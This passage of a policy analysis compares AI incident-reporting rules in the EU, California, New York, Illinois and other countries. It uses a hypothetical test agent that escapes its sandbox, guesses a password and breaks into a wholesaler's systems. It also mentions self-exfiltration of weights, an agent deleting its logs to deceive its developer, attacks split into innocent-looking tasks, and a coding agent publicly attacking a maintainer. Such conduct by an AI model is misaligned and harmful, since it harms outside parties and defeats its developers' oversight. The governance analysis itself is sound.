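The EU filled part of the gap with a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Measure 9.3 of that chapter sets numerical deadlines for reporting "without undue delay" and adds an event that is not in Article 3, a serious cybersecurity breach. This includes cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere.

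| What the AI led to | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | not listed | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Reading about a break-in in the newspaper does not start it unless the developer knows, or reasonably suspects, that its own agent was responsible. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years, which would help stop evidence from disappearing, provided that somebody notices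 the incident before the logs are gone.

If the break-in at the furniture wholesaler was a "serious cybersecurity breach", a developer that had signed the Code would have to file its first report by day 14, five days after its engineer read the logs. The agent guessed a password, which sounds like a cyberattack, but it only read price lists and delivery notes, so the developer could reasonably doubt that the breach was serious. The Code makes reporting depend on how serious the break-in was instead of whether the agent did harm, and the developer can at least judge seriousness from its own logs.

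Paragraph 103 of the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, also from July 2025, supports the Code by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents that providers should report. The Commission published a reporting form in November. Its fields match the information that the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that filing a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. However, Article 55 doesn't stop the AI Office from fining a developer for a failing that the developer's own report reveals. US pilots who report to NASA get much more protection, because the aviation regulator waives the penalty.

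Neither the Code nor the guidelines would bind a court. Only Parliament and the member states, which wrote Article 3, can amend it. The Commission can publish its interpretation, but the Court of Justice of the European Union decides what the law means. If the AI Office fined a developer for not reporting a harmless break-in, the developer could argue before the Court that the definition lists four harms and that a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. The Commission would presumably reply that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public security, and that a reporting duty for these models makes little sense if it excludes break-ins. That is a respectable argument about the law's purpose, but judges tend to require clear wording before they uphold a fine.

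Article 55 gives the Code its authority by letting providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Developers that don't sign have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". They could propose to report only the four harms in Article 3 and argue that the law requires nothing more. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches therefore binds signatories more firmly than other developers.

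### Models that never reached the market

The wording on internal models is worse because it leaves doubt about whether the Act applies at all. Article 3 excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also excludes such models from the scope of the whole Act. "Placing on the market" means supplying a model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. On a plain reading, a developer in San Francisco that tests an unreleased model on servers in Texas has no obligations to the AI Office, even if the model breaks into the systems of a company in Lyon.

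There are at least three ways around this reading, and none of them is secure.

The Act may cover an internal model that a frontier developer uses in its own business. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. However, Article 3 defines "putting into service" as supply for first use to a customer or for the provider's own use "in the Union". The Act therefore plausibly applies if engineers in a Paris office write code with the unreleased model, but probably not if only engineers in San Francisco do.

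The internal model may also be a new version of one already on sale. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. An experimental version of a released model would therefore be covered from the start, but a model from a new training run would be covered only once it is released. This is odd, because the model from the new run is likely to be the more capable of the two and the one its developer understands less.

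Finally, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the furniture case is hard to classify as such testing, even though the agent reached the open internet. Article 3 defines testing in real-world conditions as an activity carried out "with a view to gathering reliable and robust data" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and the developer meant to keep the agent inside a simulation.

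The EU made the exclusion so that researchers would not have to deal with a product law before they had a product. That is sensible for most research, because a model that stays on a laboratory's computers can't hurt anybody outside. But an agent with hacking skills and a network connection can do harm on the day of its first test. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". The legislators evidently thought that some dangers arise before release, but they applied the duty to companies whose models are on the market.

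Legal commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, the most prominent incident so far. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (also published by LawAI), argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If specialists can't agree on this case, a developer's lawyers will usually be able to justify not reporting a smaller one without stretching the text.

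### One system, one cause

The Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. It does not seem to have published a final version, and its page on the guidance has only the draft. The Omnibus has removed much of the urgency. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) noted that the draft leaves out Article 55(1)(c), so it would not have settled the questions about models.

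The draft's best-known critics, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), work on cooperation between AI systems. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, they argue that it assumes harm comes from a single failure of a single system. They give the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which began reacting to one another and pushed prices up although nobody had told them to collude. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, automated traders responded to each other so quickly that nearly a trillion dollars of value disappeared within minutes. No single program had malfunctioned in either case.

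These examples show a real problem, but they are not ideal for Article 73. Neither petrol pricing nor share trading is on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so better guidance would not have made them reportable. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also expected the guidelines to become legally binding in August 2026. That was doubtful even before the Omnibus, because guidance of this kind explains a law without adding to it.

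Their other example is closer to the incidents of 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used its Claude models to attack companies by breaking the work into small tasks that looked innocent individually but caused harm together. Fernández Ashman and colleagues think the draft would not clearly make such an attack reportable. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in the Act itself, which has no provision for combining related incidents. DORA, by contrast, requires banks to count IT failures with the same root cause together.

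The Act itself is more flexible than the draft guidance. It covers incidents that lead to harm "indirectly", and Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, so a provider whose system was one of several causes could still owe a report. But the provider may not realise this. If twelve agents from one developer break into a company together, the developer can read all twelve logs and file one report. If the agents belong to four developers, each may find a few harmless-looking steps in its own logs and conclude that it has nothing to report. The victim or a regulator with access to all four sets of logs will probably have to connect the steps.

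### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the usual order. The office first requests information under Article 91, setting a deadline and warning of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The office sent its first requests before the end of August.

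The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The AI Office would have to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer that had followed the literal wording of Article 3 would have a decent defence. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

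The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers, but over AI systems rather than models. When a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, the office can enter the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day until the company cooperates. An order to preserve data would be especially useful after an autonomous incident, because developers may delete logs quickly. But the office can enter premises only in the EU, and most frontier developers keep their laboratories in the United States. If the agent was running on an internal model in a test, the developer can also argue that it had not put any system into service for the office to inspect.

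The office is also trying to learn of incidents from people other than the developer. It has hired 38 more staff, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and opened an encrypted inbox where people who work with a model provider can report violations anonymously. Fernández Ashman and colleagues had complained that the draft guidance offered whistleblowers no way to report, and the inbox partly addresses this. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. Anyone can use a separate complaints tool, but not for complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. If the furniture wholesaler found the strange login and suspected that a developer had failed to report it, the wholesaler could not use that tool, and neither of the other two channels was built for companies like it.

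## California, New York and Illinois, 2025 to 2026: state reporting laws

When the EU's Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, no US state required frontier developers to report AI incidents. A year later, three states had passed laws requiring it. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied its definition of a reportable incident almost word for word, so the three laws usually have the same gaps.

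### What the California Report advised

The California Report of June 2025 gave fairly specific advice on how to build a reporting system, though it took no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the state to start with a small set of tightly defined harms, because some older systems had collected so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find. The agency in charge would then review the reports often for unanticipated dangers and revise the criteria. Lawmakers could let the agency widen the criteria on its own. California had already amended its data breach reporting law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

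Under this plan, developers would have to report and users could choose to. The agency would pass reports to regulators with relevant expertise, and might share anonymised findings with other developers. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that many people ignore reporting duties, citing evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines. They thought reporting worked better when companies also wanted to know about the risk, or when the law offered a safe harbour, which protects those who report promptly and candidly from some penalties.

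Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which AI Safety Newsletter describes as an attempt to turn the report's recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 starts with narrow criteria, requires developers to report incidents and lets the public report them too, but it leaves out most of the provisions that would have let the system grow. Cal OES, the emergency office that receives the reports, cannot expand the list of reportable incidents, and the law has no procedure for warning other developers about a particular problem. The law keeps reports confidential but offers no safe harbour.

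### SB 53: the models and the four kinds of incident

Later fine-tuning counts towards SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Any company that has started to train a model above this threshold must report incidents, because the law's separate revenue threshold applies only to the heavier duties.

SB 53 used the same computing threshold that Newsom had objected to in SB 1047, but it placed a lighter burden on developers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's compulsory audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

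A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

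The clause on weights would exclude almost every theft of them, because copying a file does not itself injure anyone. If the thieves used the model a year later to design a weapon that killed someone, the developer would only then have to report the theft to California, long after the state could have helped track down the file.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human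 oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. California's lawmakers therefore anticipated agents that hack on their own, but under this clause a developer has to report such hacking only if it causes harm on the scale described above.

Intangible property counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so deleted data could qualify, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. By contrast, LawAI reads "property" in the EU's AI Act to mean physical objects.

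The wording leaves some doubt about whether the full toll has to occur. Suppose a criminal uses an agent to attack a hospital's network, and three patients die when hundreds could have. The Attorney General could argue that a catastrophic risk had at least partly materialised. The developer would answer that the law defines the risk by its toll, which is the more natural reading. The clause on loss of control might not apply either, since the agent did what the criminal wanted.

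The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm, and it covers only deception of the developer. It would not cover an agent that sends a fake invoice to a clerk at the furniture wholesaler to get her password. It comes closer to applying if the agent deletes its own log entries to hide the break-in from the engineers, because that would be deception to subvert monitoring, in a test designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. The developer would still have to decide whether hiding the theft of forty price lists "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

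### What a California report contains and who reads it

Ordinary reports go to Cal OES within 15 days. Warnings of imminent danger go to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could comply in a paragraph, without naming the model version, the tools the agent had or the company it broke into. Updates are optional, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires them. SB 53 also has no rule on how long a developer must keep an agent's logs. LawAI's complaint that the reports are too thin seems fair, because an investigator couldn't work out from such a paragraph why an agent acted as it did.

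Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are the most likely way for the state to learn of a problem with an unreleased model when nobody has been hurt. But because they cover assessments rather than individual events, a developer that thought the furniture break-in was unimportant could leave it out. Even a candid developer might not mention it until three months later.

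Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The wholesaler isn't on the list of recipients, and it can't get the report through a public records request because the law exempts these reports from disclosure, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

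SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but gives it no power to demand logs, question engineers or order a fix. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the law for ignoring it.

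Employees may tell the state about incidents that their employer doesn't report. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who work on critical safety risks if they disclose a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The engineer who found the furniture break-in would have trouble relying on this protection. The event wasn't reportable, so her employer broke no rule by staying silent, and she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the event revealed a danger on a catastrophic scale.

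### New York: the trigger that narrowed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a "safety incident" under the bill as a known case of critical harm, or one of four events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of such harm. The reporting clause closely resembled SB 1047's, and the four events, which ranged from autonomous behaviour to failed controls, were nearly the same. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to Willkie (2025).

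Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. New York governors often make such deals instead of vetoing a bill (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

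The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a much narrower reporting trigger, limited to the same four kinds of incident as SB 53. An agent that acts on its own is no longer reportable for that reason, even if its behaviour is clear evidence of danger. A theft of weights now counts only if it leads to death or injury, and a failure of controls is no longer on the list. In the furniture case, the state could have argued under the first version that the test's controls had failed and that the agent's behaviour showed an increased risk, but the amended version leaves it with almost no argument.

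The amendments reduced the kinds of event that must be reported but extended the reporting duty to more companies. The original law applied only to large developers and to models that cost more than $100 million to train, while the final reporting duty covers every company that trains a model above the computing threshold. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

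New York kept its 72-hour deadline. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point should stop a developer from waiting until its investigation is finished, although its lawyers could argue that the "or" allows the later date. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer that tests an internal model only in California may not have to report incidents to New York, unless an agent that enters a server in Manhattan counts as "operating" there.

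New York did improve on California by sending the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has received reports of cyberattacks from banks and insurers for years. Large developers pay the office's costs, so it depends less on the state budget. The office can also make rules, including ones that require more information after an incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, several months before the Hugging Face breach.

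### Illinois: reports and audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53 and sets the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72 hours only when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and omits the alternative starting point in New York's law. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so the Attorney General, who can sue, doesn't have to wait for the agency to forward them.

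Illinois also requires an independent audit every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

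In the text the state Senate passed, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so the auditor might never check whether the developer had reported everything it should. However, a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. An auditor who found that engineers had taken nine days to read the logs of a hacking test could say so, even though the break-in was not reportable.

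| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Autonomous behaviour, loss or misuse of weights, failed controls or unauthorised use, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
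| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Investigative power in the law | Attorney General could demand the full safety protocol and audit report | None specific to incidents | None specific to incidents, but the office can require more information by rule | None specific to incidents, but both recipients can read redacted audit reports |
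| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### Are the triggers too narrow?

LawAI thinks the reporting thresholds are too high. Defenders of the state laws can reply that a narrow trigger makes it clear what developers must report. A company knows whether somebody has died, but it could spend weeks debating whether odd behaviour is evidence of increased risk. This is a good argument for the clauses that apply only when someone has died or been injured. But it doesn't justify the deception clause, which is about as vague as anything in SB 1047, or rule out other clear triggers, such as unauthorised access to somebody else's computer.

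Narrow triggers also keep out trivial reports, which is why Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with them. Too many trivial reports are a real danger for a system as broad as CISA's, but a much smaller one under these state laws. If a dozen frontier developers each reported an incident every week, a state office would receive about 600 short reports a year, which a few competent people could read.

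The political argument for a modest bill is that it could pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes as following his preference for evidence and standard disclosures over prescriptive controls. Hochul signed RAISE only with changes. So it is quite possible that insisting on a stricter law would have left all three states with nothing. But these decisions are better evidence about the bills as a whole than about their reporting triggers, since Newsom's veto message did not object to SB 1047's reporting clause and New York's legislature had passed a similar one. New York's trigger seems to have narrowed largely because the state adopted California's text, which spares companies from complying with two definitions.

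Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois law, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reports. The comparison with air travel suggests a wider reporting trigger than the law's, since airlines must report an in-flight fire even if no one is hurt.

More seriously, the states adopted only half of the California Report's advice. A narrow start makes sense if the agency learns from the first reports and then widens the criteria. Under SB 53, Cal OES never receives reports of most of the events that could help it understand straying agents, so its first annual summary could be nearly empty even after a bad year. Legislators might then conclude that all is well. The legislature must approve any change to SB 53's trigger, including those proposed in late 2026.

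New York may have a quicker way to expand reporting, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The law doesn't limit these to critical safety incidents, so the office could try to require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission. Developers would probably object that the legislature has already defined what must be reported and that an agency can't change the definition. Still, New York has come closer than California to following the advice of California's experts.

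## Other national rules and cooperation between governments

An AI agent on the open internet can enter a server in any country, whatever law its developer has to follow at home. Outside the EU and the three US states, few laws oblige the developer to report this as an AI incident. China sets shorter deadlines than the EU or those states, but its deadlines come from a general cybersecurity rule and apply to the company whose network is affected.

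### China, South Korea, the UK and Singapore

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on cybersecurity incidents in December 2023. According to Convergence Analysis, the draft had four grades of severity and required reports on the top three within one hour. These included incidents that interrupted critical infrastructure for more than 30 minutes, disrupted water, power or transport for more than 100,000 people, or directly cost more than 5 million yuan (about $694,000). The final rules, which took effect on 1 November 2025, kept the one-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure and gave most other companies four hours.

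An operator can measure how long an outage lasts, so these thresholds are easier to apply than the EU's "serious and irreversible" disruption. But like CIRCIA, the rules rely on the operator to report, which is a weakness when the operator doesn't notice the intrusion. The break-in at the furniture wholesaler would also fall below all of these thresholds.

Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. A provider would have to report a chatbot that wrote banned text, but probably not an agent that guessed a stranger's password. The government issued a policy document on agents in May 2026, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*,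 add that the regulator recently began to require traceability, safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. Better traceability would help investigators after an incident, but only if they learned that it had happened.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Its safety article applies to systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The act does not seem to set a deadline for telling the ministry about a particular incident. A developer could describe its monitoring in detail but leave out an individual incident, such as a break-in.

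The UK has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models, as it did in July 2026, and had published findings on more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for its US counterpart. The institute can learn a great deal about a model's capabilities, but developers have no duty to tell it what their models have done. UK data protection law requires the organisation that held the data to report a personal data breach within 72 hours. If the agent had opened the wholesaler's staff records, the wholesaler would have had to report the breach.

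Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions, have people approve important steps and keep monitoring the agent once it is in use. A developer that followed this advice would have been less likely to leave a route from the sandbox to the internet. However, the framework is voluntary, so developers that ignore it do not have to explain why to the government.

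### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led its comparison, to which companies such as Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. It covers 22 indicators of how well countries have prepared for frontier AI risks. For the indicator on incidents and near misses, the researchers checked six things:

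- whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents;
- whether a law or formal rule requires reports;
- whether reporting explicitly covers near misses or hazards;
- whether institutions have formal arrangements to pass the information to each other or to the public;
- whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents since 2024;
- whether officials have responded to incidents in the country that public databases list.

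They then gave each country the highest grade it qualified for.

| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A channel, a duty, sharing arrangements and published records, plus either near-miss coverage or official responses to listed incidents |
| A | A channel, a duty and published records |
| B | Any one of a channel, a duty or sharing arrangements; or both published records and official responses |
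| C | Published records or official responses |
| D | None of these |

Only six of the 24 countries earned an S or A for incident reporting, compared with 16 for setting AI standards. Only two of the 22 indicators had lower results than incident reporting. The grades are fairly generous, because a single official web form for AI incidents is enough for a B, and a country can earn an S without covering near misses.

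The researchers relied on what was public by 31 August 2026 and recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence, so confidential systems tend to get low grades. Cal OES had not published a summary by then, so an outsider could hardly have known whether it had handled any reports. Other choices raise the grades. State laws can count towards a country's grade, and EU law counts for France, Germany and Italy, although SB 53 and the AI Act both leave out many autonomous incidents. But the method excludes general cybersecurity rules, so China's one-hour deadline wouldn't count, even though it would presumably apply if an agent caused a citywide blackout.

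The real number of countries with a working system could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than six. The World Internet Conference does not rank countries or extend its findings beyond its sample, which includes 13 rich countries. The grades also do not show whether any of the six governments would have heard about a harmless break-in.

### What would make a report usable abroad

The OECD designed its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, to make national reports compatible. Its 29 criteria cover the harm, the people affected, and the AI system and its use. Each country can adapt the framework to its own laws. The World Internet Conference recommends building on the framework, with common fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm.

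A shared form would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a Californian developer's agent breaks into a wholesaler's systems in Osaka and deletes its own log entries, and the developer decides that SB 53's deception clause applies and reports the incident. SB 53 requires so little detail that Japanese officials might not be able to identify the wholesaler from the report, or check whether the agent had entered other systems in Japan. They would need the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent contacted and the credentials it used.

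Foreign governments might never see a report filed under SB 53, because the law doesn't list them among the recipients. The US federal government could pass on a report from Cal OES, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. A government that received the report, such as Japan's, would also have to protect the developer's secrets, or the developer would probably disclose even less in the next one. If several countries received reports of the same event, they would need a common reference number to avoid counting it more than once.

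Governments would also need to agree on what "severe" means. China's rules measure outages and financial losses, SB 53 mostly counts deaths and very large damage, and the EU's AI Act uses the word "serious" without a numerical threshold. Gomez and colleagues found the same difficulty with companies' own figures. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations. The two measures overlap, but nobody can add them together or use them to tell which company has the bigger problem.

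Only seven of the 24 countries reached the top two grades for notifying other countries of AI risks and holding joint exercises. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from public health, where the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise in April 2026 to test how information and staff would move between countries in an outbreak. A similar exercise for AI incidents would show where officials don't know whom to contact in other countries.

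### Eight criteria for escalating an incident

In 2024 Convergence Analysis found no serious proposal for coordinating AI incident reports internationally. In 2026 Gomez and colleagues presented a framework for deciding which incidents need a response from more than one government. It sorts incidents into three groups: "escalate", when governments have to coordinate; "alert", when they should share information or offer help; and "discard", when no international response is necessary.

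| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did the AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate, even without confirmed harm |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
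| 5. Harm | Has a recognised type of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | If so, escalate if criterion 6 also applies |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Escalate with severe harm; otherwise possibly alert |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Supports escalation |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share? | If so, alert |

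Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible considerations. They left out intent because officials can rarely establish it early and don't need it to decide whether to act. This suits autonomous incidents, where there may be no attacker whose intent can be investigated.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten cases, including one about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software. The case met the first two criteria, without which the assessment would have ended, but it did not trigger immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues scored the actual harm at level 2 or 3, too low to escalate however many countries the users lived in. They then judged the case a strong near miss, because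 someone who exploited the weakness could have done harm at level 4 or 5, so the result was an alert. If criminals had found the database first, done severe harm and forced several countries to work together to contain it, the same criteria would have led to escalation.

Another test case involved truly autonomous action. A volunteer software maintainer rejected a change offered by a coding agent, which then researched him by itself and attacked him publicly. This case also ended as an alert, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so a government receiving the alert would have had no developer to question.

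The handling of the furniture case would depend on what "loss of control" means in criterion 3. If it includes failing to notice the agent's break-in for nine days, governments would have to coordinate over an incident involving forty files of price lists. Otherwise, the case would probably lead to an alert as a near miss. An alert seems better because other developers could then check their own sandboxes, but criterion 3 needs a definition of "loss of control" that reliably leads to that result.

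The tests are weak evidence that the framework works, because its designers chose the cases and ran the tests themselves. Five cases were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The escalations for deepfakes and psychological harm seem inconsistent with the written rule, because neither case reached level 4 in any single category on the severity scale. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently.

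A bigger obstacle is that no international body is responsible for receiving these reports. The nuclear industry has had one since 1986, when governments adopted a convention on early notification five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention requires a state to tell others about an accident whose radiation could affect them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency passes the information on.

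### The US-China channel

The US and China made a more modest announcement after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their officials had discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

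ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls these "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls them "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term, but the Chinese statement didn't use it. The difference is probably harmless, although "SI incidents" could be read narrowly to exclude a break-in by an ordinary model.

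More importantly, neither sentence defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a Chinese blog with links to the state broadcaster, lists similar questions it wants the governments to settle: which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them doesn't. Its main example is a model that escapes or gets out of control, so at least some people close to the Chinese side have autonomous incidents in mind.

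Progress since September has been slow. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrases Bessent as telling an audience on 10 November that the countries "are establishing" a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. If officials were still setting it up in November, it can't have carried warnings about the summer's break-ins. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, but it mentions no warning sent by either side. The governments chose 27 November for the next session of the AI dialogue, UDN reports.

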